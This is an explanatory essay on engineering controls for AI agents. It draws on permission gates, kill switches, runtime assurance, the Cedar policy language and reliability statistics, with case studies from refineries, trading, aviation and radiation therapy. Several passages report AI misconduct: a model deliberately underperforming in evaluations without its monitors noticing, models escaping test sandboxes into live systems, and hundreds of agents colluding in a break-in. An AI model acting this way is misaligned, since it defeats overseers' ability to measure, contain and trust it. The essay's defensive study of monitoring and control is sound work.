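The same rules would suit the invoice company. Suppose it needs to turn off its duplicate-invoice check for an afternoon while it moves to new accounting software. A manager could authorise this until 17:00, lower the hourly cap from $50,000 to $5,000, and have an employee compare each payment with the old records. At 17:00, the gate would refuse all payments unless the check was working again. Without a rule like this, somebody would probably turn the check off and forget to turn it back on.

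Bypasses tend to last longer than planned. Derbyshire notes that plants often assume a repair will take eight hours, which can be very optimistic. The new edition therefore requires them to identify spare parts and keep them available. He expects the changes to make plants safer but gives no accident figures to show by how much.

### Triton, an attack on the safety system itself

In 2017, attackers used malware that investigators called Triton to target the safety system at a refinery. The British government said the refinery was in Saudi Arabia, Hart Energy reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the indictment of an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. Prosecutors allege that he and others designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while the plant appeared to operate normally.

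The software instead caused a fault on two occasions, and each time the safety system shut the refinery down automatically. Nobody has tested the allegations in court, but the shutdowns suggest that failing closed is valuable even when an attack takes a form the designers didn't foresee. The plant was also lucky that the software contained a mistake, because a version that caused no fault might have left the refinery running without protection.

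The refinery's safety controller had a physical key switch that served as a permission gate. With the key in the "run" position, nobody could change the controller's program. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the switch was in the "program" position, which allowed changes, while the plant was operating. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* adds that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against best practice.

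An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on the manufacturer's advice to remove the key and to have operators' screens show an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position. This alarm is a tripwire that would fire before anyone changed the program, whereas a fingerprint of the program could only reveal the change afterwards. The invented company could set the same kind of alarm to fire whenever its limits file becomes writable, even if nobody has edited the file.

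A disabled safety system does no damage to a plant until something else goes wrong or attackers also interfere with the process. This is one reason to treat a triggered tripwire as urgent even when no harm has occurred, as when a payment monitor has been muted but no money is missing.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of faulty automated trading on 1 August 2012. The best account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The order is unusually detailed, but it is the regulator's version, since Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

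The software at fault was an order router. It took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the market. The failure built up over nine years:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares. They didn't test Power Peg again.
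3. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code that was supposed to replace Power Peg, but missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers' orders were complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion in unintended short positions.

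From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the problem before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A message that people have learned to ignore is a poor tripwire, even if its content is correct. Comparing fingerprints of the code on the eight servers would also have exposed the one that differed, though someone would still have had to act on the mismatch.

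After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped trading almost at once.

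Knight's staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad software update, but here it caused the old Power Peg code to start running on those servers too. Staff were confident in a wrong diagnosis, and they had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If they had disconnected the router before diagnosing the fault, this mistake would not have added to the losses.

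The SEC also criticised how Knight had responded to an earlier accident. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but didn't check whether its other systems could send bad orders for different reasons. Replit and Railway both closed the gaps that led to their customers' data being deleted. Knight's experience suggests they should look for similar gaps elsewhere.

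### Limits before the trade, and a switch after it

The US already had a rule against this kind of accident. SEC Rule 15c3-5, which applied to most firms' controls from 2011, makes brokers check orders before they reach the market. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The rule covers both individual orders and bursts of orders.

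These controls resemble the invoice company's gate, with its cap on each payment, its hourly total and its comparison of invoice numbers. The main difference is that the SEC requires a broker to have a total limit. Knight checked customers' orders earlier in the chain but did not adequately check the orders that its router sent out. A gate at the front of an agent's workflow could fail in the same way. If the company checked invoices when they arrived but not the payment orders that the agent produced from them, one genuine invoice could still lead to a hundred payments.

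The rule also requires the limits to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). A customer who trades through a broker normally can't set the limits on its own trading, just as an AI agent shouldn't be able to edit its own limits.

Every year the broker's chief executive has to certify that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found that this didn't certify that the controls themselves complied. Earlier, Knight's staff had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

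SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule. The trading loss was much larger and had already given other firms a strong reason to improve their controls. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still lists firms that exempted some types of order from their price checks or set unreasonable limits. Others relied on an outside company's controls without understanding how they worked. A business that buys an agent with a built-in permission gate could easily make this last mistake.

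The EU also requires trading firms to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which took effect in January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. The firm can then cancel the orders from one source and leave the rest in place, much as an operator can cut off a single AI agent if each agent has its own bank key.

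Article 15 of the regulation also requires the system to disable a strategy automatically after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. The limit counts repetitions, so nobody has to judge whether the trades are good. It could have stopped a runaway program like Power Peg, and a similar counter would stop an invoice agent stuck in a loop.

The kill function only cancels orders that haven't been executed. Knight had already made 4 million trades when its router stopped, and it still held the unwanted shares. Prices could move against the firm until it sold them. Stopping is therefore only the first step in reaching a safe state in trading, and limits applied before a trade matter more than the kill function.

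### How MCAS acted on one bad sensor

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. It tilted the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air seemed too high. Two sensors, one on each side of the nose, measured this angle, but the original MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a reading that was far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down each time, although the aircraft was flying normally. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS responded to the reading as programmed, and nothing compared it with the other sensor's reading.

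MCAS moved the horizontal tail, which strongly affects whether an aircraft climbs or dives. At low speed, one activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, whereas Boeing had assumed a limit of 0.6 degrees in an early safety assessment. When a pilot used the electric controls to raise the nose, MCAS paused, but it could make another full movement five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it activated more than 20 times.

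Like the invoice company's cap on a single payment, the 2.5-degree limit restricted each action but not the total. Repeated MCAS activations could therefore move the tail much further than 2.5 degrees unless the pilots kept reversing them. Someone who assessed only one activation would have badly underestimated the danger.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But they had to recognise the problem first, and before the Lion Air crash Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual it gave to pilots. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them. By then MCAS had already moved the tail a long way, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to move it back easily by hand. They turned the power on again, and MCAS moved the tail once more. The switches had stopped MCAS but left the aircraft in a dangerous position, much as a kill switch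 can stop an agent but leave its payments in place.

An alarm meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed had also failed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, and most hadn't. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but decided that the fix could wait for a later software update. The airlines and most of their pilots thought they had a working alarm.

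The American aviation regulator approved a redesign in November 2020. It makes three changes to MCAS:

- The software compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.
- It activates only once each time the sensors show that the nose is too high.
- It can never move the tail so far that pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the control column.

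Comparing the sensors doesn't show which one is right, and it wouldn't help if both failed in the same way. But pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS, so turning it off when the sensors disagree is reasonable. The last two changes help even if both sensors are wrong, because they limit MCAS errors to ones that a pilot has the strength and time to correct.

### A simple controller that takes over in time

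The redesign of MCAS limits what an automatic system can do. In another approach, runtime assurance, a simple, trusted controller takes over before a more complicated one causes an accident. The complicated controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, while a small program monitors the machine's state and decides when to switch. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s.

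The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. If the monitoring program checks every T seconds and the machine is now in state x, the complicated controller may continue only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, T) is every state the machine could get into before the next check, whatever the complicated controller does. If any of those states is outside R, the simple controller takes over now, because at the next check it might be too late.

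A hypothetical driverless car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second. Its simple controller only brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. The program checks ten times a second, and between checks the complicated controller can at worst accelerate the car by 2 metres per second every second. Before the next check, the car could travel 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 20.2² / (2 × 5), or 40.8 metres. The simple controller therefore has to take over when the wall is about 43 metres away.

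Nobody has to understand the complicated controller to do this calculation, even if it is a neural network that misclassifies the wall as a shadow with high confidence. But the calculation does depend on the sensors and the brakes. On a wet road where the car slows by only 3 metres per second every second, it would need about 70 metres to stop, so switching at 43 metres would be far too late.

For aircraft with functions too complex to verify fully, the aviation standard ASTM F3269 calls for a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers have to establish confidence in those parts, but they can hold the complex function to a lower standard. This resembles Anderson's argument for keeping the reference monitor small, except that the aircraft also needs a safe action to switch to.

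The best-known example in service is the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began using in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a digital map of the ground. The system takes control only when the path is about to come within a set margin of the ground, then performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

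In a 2016 training flight, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft up before he could respond. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. Prevented accidents are usually hard to count, but these can be identified from flight recordings that show the aircraft diving towards the ground until the system acted.

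The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system put avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. Staying out of the way ranked above preventing collisions because pilots would have switched off a system that often interrupted low flying. The system waits until the last safe moment to act, so it rarely interrupts pilots, and they can override it. People also switch off permission gates that raise too many false alarms, as some users do with Claude Code's prompts.

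MCAS and the F-16's system can both move an aircraft off the path its pilot intended, so comparing them doesn't show that people should always make the final decision. The F-16's system acts only when waiting longer would make recovery impossible, and its manoeuvre leaves the aircraft level or climbing. The original MCAS could act repeatedly on one bad reading when there was no danger, and each action made the flight less safe.

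Payments have no obvious equivalent of pulling up, because money that has reached a stranger's account may never come back. But a company can create one by adding a delay, which works somewhat like the altitude a pilot needs to pull out of a dive. If the bank holds each order for an hour, a simple program can check it against the purchase records and cancel it if they don't match, before the money leaves. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions protects databases in the same way.

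### What Therac-25 lost

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation is the standard account.

The Therac-20, an earlier model than the Therac-25, had independent hardware interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The makers removed many of these interlocks from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Investigators later found that the Therac-20's software contained one of the same faults, but there it had only blown fuses because the interlocks stopped the beam. For years this kept anyone from noticing the error, and the good safety record made the software look more reliable than it was.

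In some of the accidents, the machine stopped itself and displayed a code such as "Malfunction 54". Operators saw such messages often and could continue treatment by pressing a single key. In one case, an operator did so after the patient had already received an overdose. The manufacturer later added independent hardware protection.

A company could repeat this mistake with an agent. Suppose the invoice agent has run for a year without a serious loss, and managers decide it no longer needs the $5,000 cap. Before removing the cap, they should check how many bad payments it has blocked. If it has blocked 30, the good record is partly due to the cap.

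### How the controls compare

The table sets the three industries side by side. The aircraft column combines the redesigned 737 MAX with the F-16.

| | Chemical plant | Trading firm | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Interlocks keep equipment from starting in unsafe conditions | Software rejects orders over price, size or total limits | MCAS acts once, and only if two sensors agree |
| Stop | A separate system shuts valves or cuts power, and people have a button | The firm cancels all unexecuted orders | 737 pilots cut power to the tail motor, and the F-16's system pulls up |
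| Alarm on the controls | Bypasses and open key switches show up on operators' screens | Mostly periodic reviews | 737 pilots get a warning when the sensors disagree |
| Safe state | Engineers define one for each function, such as a shut inlet | No new orders, but the firm may still hold unwanted shares | MCAS off, or wings level and nose up |
| Testing | Regular tests from sensor to valve, and again after program changes | Tests before release and a yearly review | Extensive tests before a changed system enters service |

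The alarm row has the largest gap. Plants have explicit rules for detecting when someone has weakened a safety control, while the trading rules described here depend more on periodic review. An annual review might not find a disconnected limit until months after it stopped working. The plants' approach is the better model for an agent that can make thousands of payments in a day.

### What doesn't carry over to general-purpose agents

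**Agents' actions are open-ended.** Engineers can list the ways a tank can become dangerous, because it has a level, a pressure, a temperature and a fairly small number of valves. An agent with a command line can write a new program for every task, so nobody can list all its possible actions or calculate Reach(x, T) for a company's servers as engineers can for a car.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, makes this point about Simplex and its relatives, which enforce a specification in an environment that engineers have modelled. He proposes a broader gate for agents, which blocks an action if any mandatory check fails or returns no result, regardless of the other checks. This is stricter than combining the checks into one score. With his example settings, a score let through 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked.

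Even with vetoes, the gate let through 35 of 79 harmful actions (44%) in cases that another company's model had written blind, often because it had no check for what was wrong. As Zabolotnii puts it, "a missing detector is invisible to every decision rule". His cases were synthetic and mostly concerned coding agents, so the 44% doesn't predict how often a real gate would fail. But the result illustrates why a refinery's list of hazards is so valuable, and why it is hard to write one for a general-purpose agent.

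**Agents have no agreed safe state.** For an F-16 heading for the ground, pulling up is almost always right. An agent might be answering email one minute and changing a live database the next, so no single way of stopping suits all its work. Under the plant standard, engineers define a safe state for each function in advance. A company can do that for an agent that only pays invoices, but a general-purpose agent may take on a task that the stop's designers never considered. It is probably better to withhold an agent's access to a system until someone has worked out how to stop its work there safely.

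**Agent software changes too often.** Plants retest their safety systems after changing the program, and the second edition of IEC 61511 also requires full validation. Some companies update an agent's model, instructions or tools every week, and a full test each time could cost more than the agent saves.

Separation solves part of this problem. If the gate is small and doesn't depend on the model, the company can update the agent every week without changing the gate. But a new model may behave in ways that the old gate hasn't faced before. The IEC recommends reviewing changes to a plant's ordinary controls to see whether they affect how often, or in what way, the plant needs its safety system. An upgrade that lets the invoice agent use a web browser would need such a review, even if the gate stayed the same.

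The older industries have also been wary of using AI in safety systems. The first edition of IEC 61511 required an assessment showing that certain safety computers, which plants chose for their record in earlier use, didn't use artificial intelligence. A second model that reviews an agent's actions, like the one in Claude Code, could not have met that requirement.

A company can therefore use more of the older industries' experience when its agent has a narrow job. An agent that can only pay known suppliers through one tool is somewhat like a pump with a pressure limit. If the agent can also browse the web, write programs and find its own credentials, the company can still borrow the separate limits, the bypass log and the alarm on the key switch, but it can no longer claim to have covered every dangerous action.

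## How can anyone verify that the controls hold when the agent is confidently wrong?

A company can verify its controls without predicting what its agent will do, provided that it states the claim as a limit on harm: whatever the agent requests, the damage stays within a set bound. For the invented company with the invoice agent, the claim could have three parts:

- No single payment exceeds $5,000.
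- No more than $50,000 leaves the account in any 60 minutes.
- Once the control service stops renewing the agent's permission, payments end within 65 seconds.

None of these depends on what the agent believes. A claim such as "the agent pays only genuine invoices" would depend on the agent's judgement, and nobody can yet prove such a claim about a large model.

The company also has to be able to afford the most it could lose before anyone notices an error. Without a daily cap, a mistake that started at 18:00 on a Friday could cost $3.15 million by 9:00 on Monday.

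### Testing the controls without the agent

Because the claim covers any request, the company can replace the agent with a program that makes bad requests and see whether the controls hold. The test would go like this:

1. The company copies the gate, the payment software, the logs and the alarms onto a separate system, and connects them to a program that imitates the bank.
2. A test program takes the model's place in the harness and uses the same tools and routes that the agent would.
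3. The program sends requests at and around the limits, such as $5,000.00 and $5,000.01. It also sends negative amounts, missing amounts, foreign currencies, two requests at the same instant and thousands of random combinations.
4. Meanwhile, testers break things. They disconnect the record of past payments, set a clock back or shut down the service that renews the agent's permission.
5. Afterwards, they add up what the imitation bank paid out. They don't rely on the gate's own log, because a faulty gate may also record its decisions wrongly.

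A working agent would test the gate very slowly, because few of its requests are dangerous. If one in every 1,000 were dangerous, it would take 30 million requests to produce 30,000 dangerous ones, which is more than 28 years at 120 requests an hour.

Replacing the agent also avoids the worry that a model may behave differently during a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing.

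The replica needs its own bank key and must have no route to the real bank. Charnock and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests at Anthropic in which supposedly isolated machines had internet access by mistake, and the models under test broke into three organisations' live systems.

The test is only as good as the bad requests chosen for it. Zabolotnii tested his gate for coding agents this way, with no model making the requests. He fixed the gaps that his own 87 harmful cases exposed, and the gate then let none of those cases through. But it still missed 35 of the 79 cases written by another company's model. Nineteen of those misses could be explained. Some, for example, involved obviously fake passwords, which the gate ignores by design. That left 16 of 62, or 26%, that the gate should have stopped. So somebody who didn't build the invoice company's gate should write at least some of the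 bad requests.

Random requests can also miss a weakness that a capable agent would find by searching. Charnock and colleagues suggest instructing capable models to try to escape the sandboxes a company actually uses. This is a useful addition, but a failed attempt shows only that one model didn't find a way out in the time it had.

### Proving that a gate follows its rules

If a gate is small enough, a mathematical proof can cover every possible request, which testing can't. The cloud-computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) has taken this approach with Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers have been able since March 2026 to attach policies to a gateway that intercepts their agents' tool requests and allows or denies each one.

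Customers write these policies in Cedar. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that allows a refund only if the user is John and the amount is under $500. The invoice company's rule would look similar, with a list of approved suppliers and a limit of $5,000.

Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. For a request r, the decision is

allow(r) ⇔ at least one permit rule matches r, and no forbid rule matches r

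so Cedar refuses anything that no rule covers.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar* how they checked that Cedar decides this way. They first wrote a short model of it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. They proved, among other things, that a matching forbid rule always wins, that the order of the rules makes no difference and that every decision eventually finishes. These proofs cover every possible request to the model.

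Customers run a different program from the model, written in Rust, a more widely used language. It has about 15,700 lines to the model's 1,700, and nobody has proved that the two always agree. Instead, the developers send both millions of random rules and requests and look for differences. They run each type of test for six hours a day.

Work on the model and its proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 others. One of the four could make Cedar's rule checker run forever. The random tests had missed it because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it. They also missed an error in how the production code decided whether something belonged to a group. A rule about approved suppliers might well depend on that check.

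So even Cedar, like all 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, lacks a proof of the code that customers run. Cedar does have a proven design and a daily search for places where the code departs from that design.

Developers can also use formal logic to compare two sets of rules. The main paper on the language, *Cedar* (2024), describes how to translate Cedar rules into logic so that a program can search for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. This can expose a change that looks stricter than it is. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. If someone limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items, the rule gains a condition, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount it would previously have been refused.

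The two employees who approve new limits at the invoice company could use such a program to look for any payment that the old rules blocked and the new ones would allow.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof that a gate follows its rules doesn't show that the rules are right. AWS's software can detect a rule that allows everything, or one that can never apply because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. But a limit of $50,000 typed in place of $5,000 contains no contradiction, so only someone who knows the right figure can catch it.

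The way a rule is written can also affect whether an error blocks a payment or lets it through. If Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for example because the request has no amount, it ignores that rule and decides by the others. Suppose the company permits all payments to approved suppliers and separately forbids payments over $5,000. A request without an amount could make Cedar ignore the ban and allow the payment. If the company instead permits only payments up to $5,000, the same error leaves no rule that permits the payment, so Cedar refuses it. Cedar's rule checker can rule out such errors in advance, but only for requests in the expected format.

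The proof also covers only requests that reach the gate. AWS says its enforcement applies to tool traffic that goes through the gateway. If the invoice agent can open the bank's website or finds a second bank key, it can make payments that Cedar never checks. To check for this, the company needs a list of every key that can move its money and every program that holds one. It should then try a forbidden payment by each route on the replica.

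A gate can also apply its rules correctly to false information. In one of AWS's examples, the customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the number of items comes from the model's own tool call. A rule can limit that number without confirming that it matches the customer's order.

Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so another program would have to supply the total for the past hour. If that program undercounts, a proven gate with the right rule can still let more than $50,000 through.

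Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cautioned in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. They thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no examples at the time. A payment limit is a good candidate for such a proof because the rule is short.

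### How much does a clean test record show?

Where there is no proof, the company has to count test results. Suppose a control fails on each bad request with probability p, independently of what happens on the others. The chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

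If the gate passes 300 tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To have the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. If the company changes the gate to fix the fault, it should start counting again, because a fix can introduce a new fault.

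Even a control that lets through only 1 in 10,000 bad requests may not be good enough. An agent that had gone badly wrong could send 2,880 of them a day, so one would get through about every three and a half days.

Testing can't establish the levels of safety that airliners need. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to see one failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

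They made an exception for systems that receive few requests in service but that engineers can test much faster. A payment gate is one such system. If each test takes a hundredth of a second, the company can run 30,000 in five minutes. In three and a half days it could run 30 million, enough for a bound of 1 in 10 million.

Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testing requires a way to tell whether each answer is correct. A line of code can do this for a payment cap. But if a model reviews whether an action fits what a user authorised, a person may have to judge every case, so 30,000 tests would be very expensive.

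The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the control will receive. Nobody has such a sample for a confidently wrong agent, because nobody knows in advance what it will get wrong. If none of the 30,000 tests includes a foreign currency, passing them all is little evidence that the control will work on requests that do.

A period of trouble-free service is weaker evidence still. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

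t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a failure is 50% in the next 1,000 hours and about 90% within a year. These estimates are too pessimistic if there are other good reasons to trust the system, but those reasons must come from evidence other than the failure-free record.

They used a similar formula for a development method that has succeeded in all n attempts so far, giving the next attempt a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). By analogy, if ten updates to the invoice agent have all gone well, the next one has about a 1 in 12 chance of causing trouble. That estimate is crude because updates differ, but it suggests that ten good updates are a poor reason to skip the tests on the eleventh.

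### One complicated check and one simple one

Reaching a bound of 1 in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby described another way to support such a figure, using two protections, one much simpler than the other.

Channel A is complicated and certainly imperfect, so engineers estimate the probability p_A that it fails when it has to act. Channel B is simple enough that it may contain no relevant faults at all. Engineers estimate the probability p_B that it isn't perfect. Harm requires both channels to fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect, so

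P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

If A fails once in 1,000 times and there is a 1-in-100 chance that B contains a fault, the chance that both fail together is at most 1 in 100,000. It may be lower, because the calculation assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

The final step requires independence, meaning that once the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular request gives engineers no information about whether B contains a fault. This is easier to defend than the claim that two imperfect channels fail independently, because a difficult request can make both of those channels fail together, but it can't change whether B already contained a fault.

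In practice, engineers are unsure of both probabilities, and one mistake may affect both. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that everybody misunderstood a requirement. If they did, B is faulty and A fails one time in ten; otherwise, B is perfect and A never fails. On average, A fails once in 1,000 times and B has a 1-in-100 chance of a fault. Multiplying these averages gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but A and B can fail together once in 1,000 times, which is a hundred times as often.

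For the invoice company, channel A could be a model that reviews payments and channel B could be the $5,000 cap. Current reviewers fail far more often than 1 time in 1,000. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on coding actions. With that rate and a 1-in-100 chance that the cap has a fault, the bound is about 1 in 590.

Even this applies only to payments above $5,000. For smaller errors the company depends entirely on the reviewer, unless it adds a second channel such as the comparison with purchase orders.

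The estimate for B also needs evidence. A series of tests without failures can support a claim about how often A fails, but the claim that B is probably perfect relies more on its small size, a proof and careful review. People can reasonably disagree about how much confidence those justify.

### When two checks make the same mistake

Adding a second reviewing model may help much less than it seems to. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both will miss 2.9% of them (0.17 × 0.17). But if they always miss the same actions, the second reviewer catches nothing new and the miss rate stays at 17%.

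Littlewood and Strigini explain why separately built systems tend to fall between these extremes. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one system fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose a fifth of dangerous actions are hard to recognise, and each of two reviewers misses 65% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest, or 17% overall. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, 8.7% of dangerous actions get past both reviewers, about three times the 2.9% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

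In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. They compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such versions would both fail on about one input in two million. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicted, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence. Other researchers later confirmed this, though there was some debate about the experiments.

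People and models may also share blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers stopped 13.6% of the commands overall, but only about 5% (six of 116) of those the automated reviewer had missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16.

Having a different model review an agent's actions doesn't help much if both receive the same false information. Suppose an agent has to clear out a test copy of a customer database, but someone has named the live database "customers-test". The agent is sure that the deletion is harmless. A reviewing model from another company and the person who approves the request both see the same name and agree. The live data could then be deleted even if all three reasoned correctly from what they saw.

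A useful second check would use a different source of information. For example, simple code could check whether any customers had used the database in the past hour, or the company could give the agent a credential that works only on test systems. The credential would protect the data even if everyone believed the wrong name.

The company can look for weaknesses that the controls share by breaking one thing at a time on the replica and counting how many controls fail. It could stop a server, corrupt the supplier list, set a clock wrong or give the test program an administrator's password.

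To find out how often two reviewers miss the same actions, the company has to run both on the same cases. In 1,000 dangerous cases, it would expect both reviewers to miss about 29 if their misses were independent and 87 under the pattern described above, so a test of that size could distinguish the two possibilities.

For very rare failures, such a test is impractical. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. An engineer could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

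### Faults that stay hidden until someone needs the switch

People may notice a broken payment gate because it blocks good payments, but a kill switch can be broken for months without anyone knowing. A proof test periodically exercises a protective function to find such hidden faults.

Let λ be the number of hidden faults a year and T the time in years between tests. The chance that a fault appears between two tests is about λT. On average it appears halfway through, so the function is broken for half the period. Over the long run, the share of time when the function wouldn't work is therefore about

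λT / 2

If equipment develops 0.01 faults a year, testing it yearly gives an average unavailability of 0.005, meaning it would be unavailable in one emergency in 200. Testing the same equipment every five years gives 0.025, or one in 40.

The IEC's standards for plants use this kind of figure to define safety integrity levels. For functions that rarely have to act, level 1 allows a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so 0.025 falls in level 1 and 0.005 in level 2. To claim a level, a plant also has to meet requirements for design and development.

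At their strictest level, the standards face the same difficulty that Butler and Finelli described. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard behind the plant rules, highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

An agent's kill switch probably breaks more often than a valve, because companies keep changing the software around it. Nobody seems to have published a fault rate. The table uses an invented rate of one hidden fault a year alongside the rate from the example above:

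| Hidden faults a year | Time between tests | Chance that the switch is broken | Level with that failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 years | 0.025 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 year | 0.005 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.37 | None |
| 1 | 1 month | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 day | 0.0014 | 2 |

The 0.37 comes from the exact formula, because the approximation λT/2 is accurate only when λT is small. The company can easily test a software switch every day, and daily testing makes up for a high fault rate.

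The arithmetic holds only if each test finds every fault. Suppose the daily test finds 90% of them because, for example, it confirms that the harness stops but doesn't check whether the bank still accepts the agent's key. If only a yearly drill reveals the other 10%, those faults alone make the switch unavailable about 5% of the time. Testing more than once a day wouldn't improve that figure, but checking the key in the daily test would.

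### Drills with groups of agents

A stand-down drill tests the whole process of stopping agents. An article in Homeland Security News Wire defines it as a check that an agent ordered to stand down has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any systems. The article argues that organisations should run the drill while agents are working as a team.

A drill on one agent wouldn't reveal whether another would pick up its unfinished work. In the Hugging Face break-in, according to METR's investigation, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

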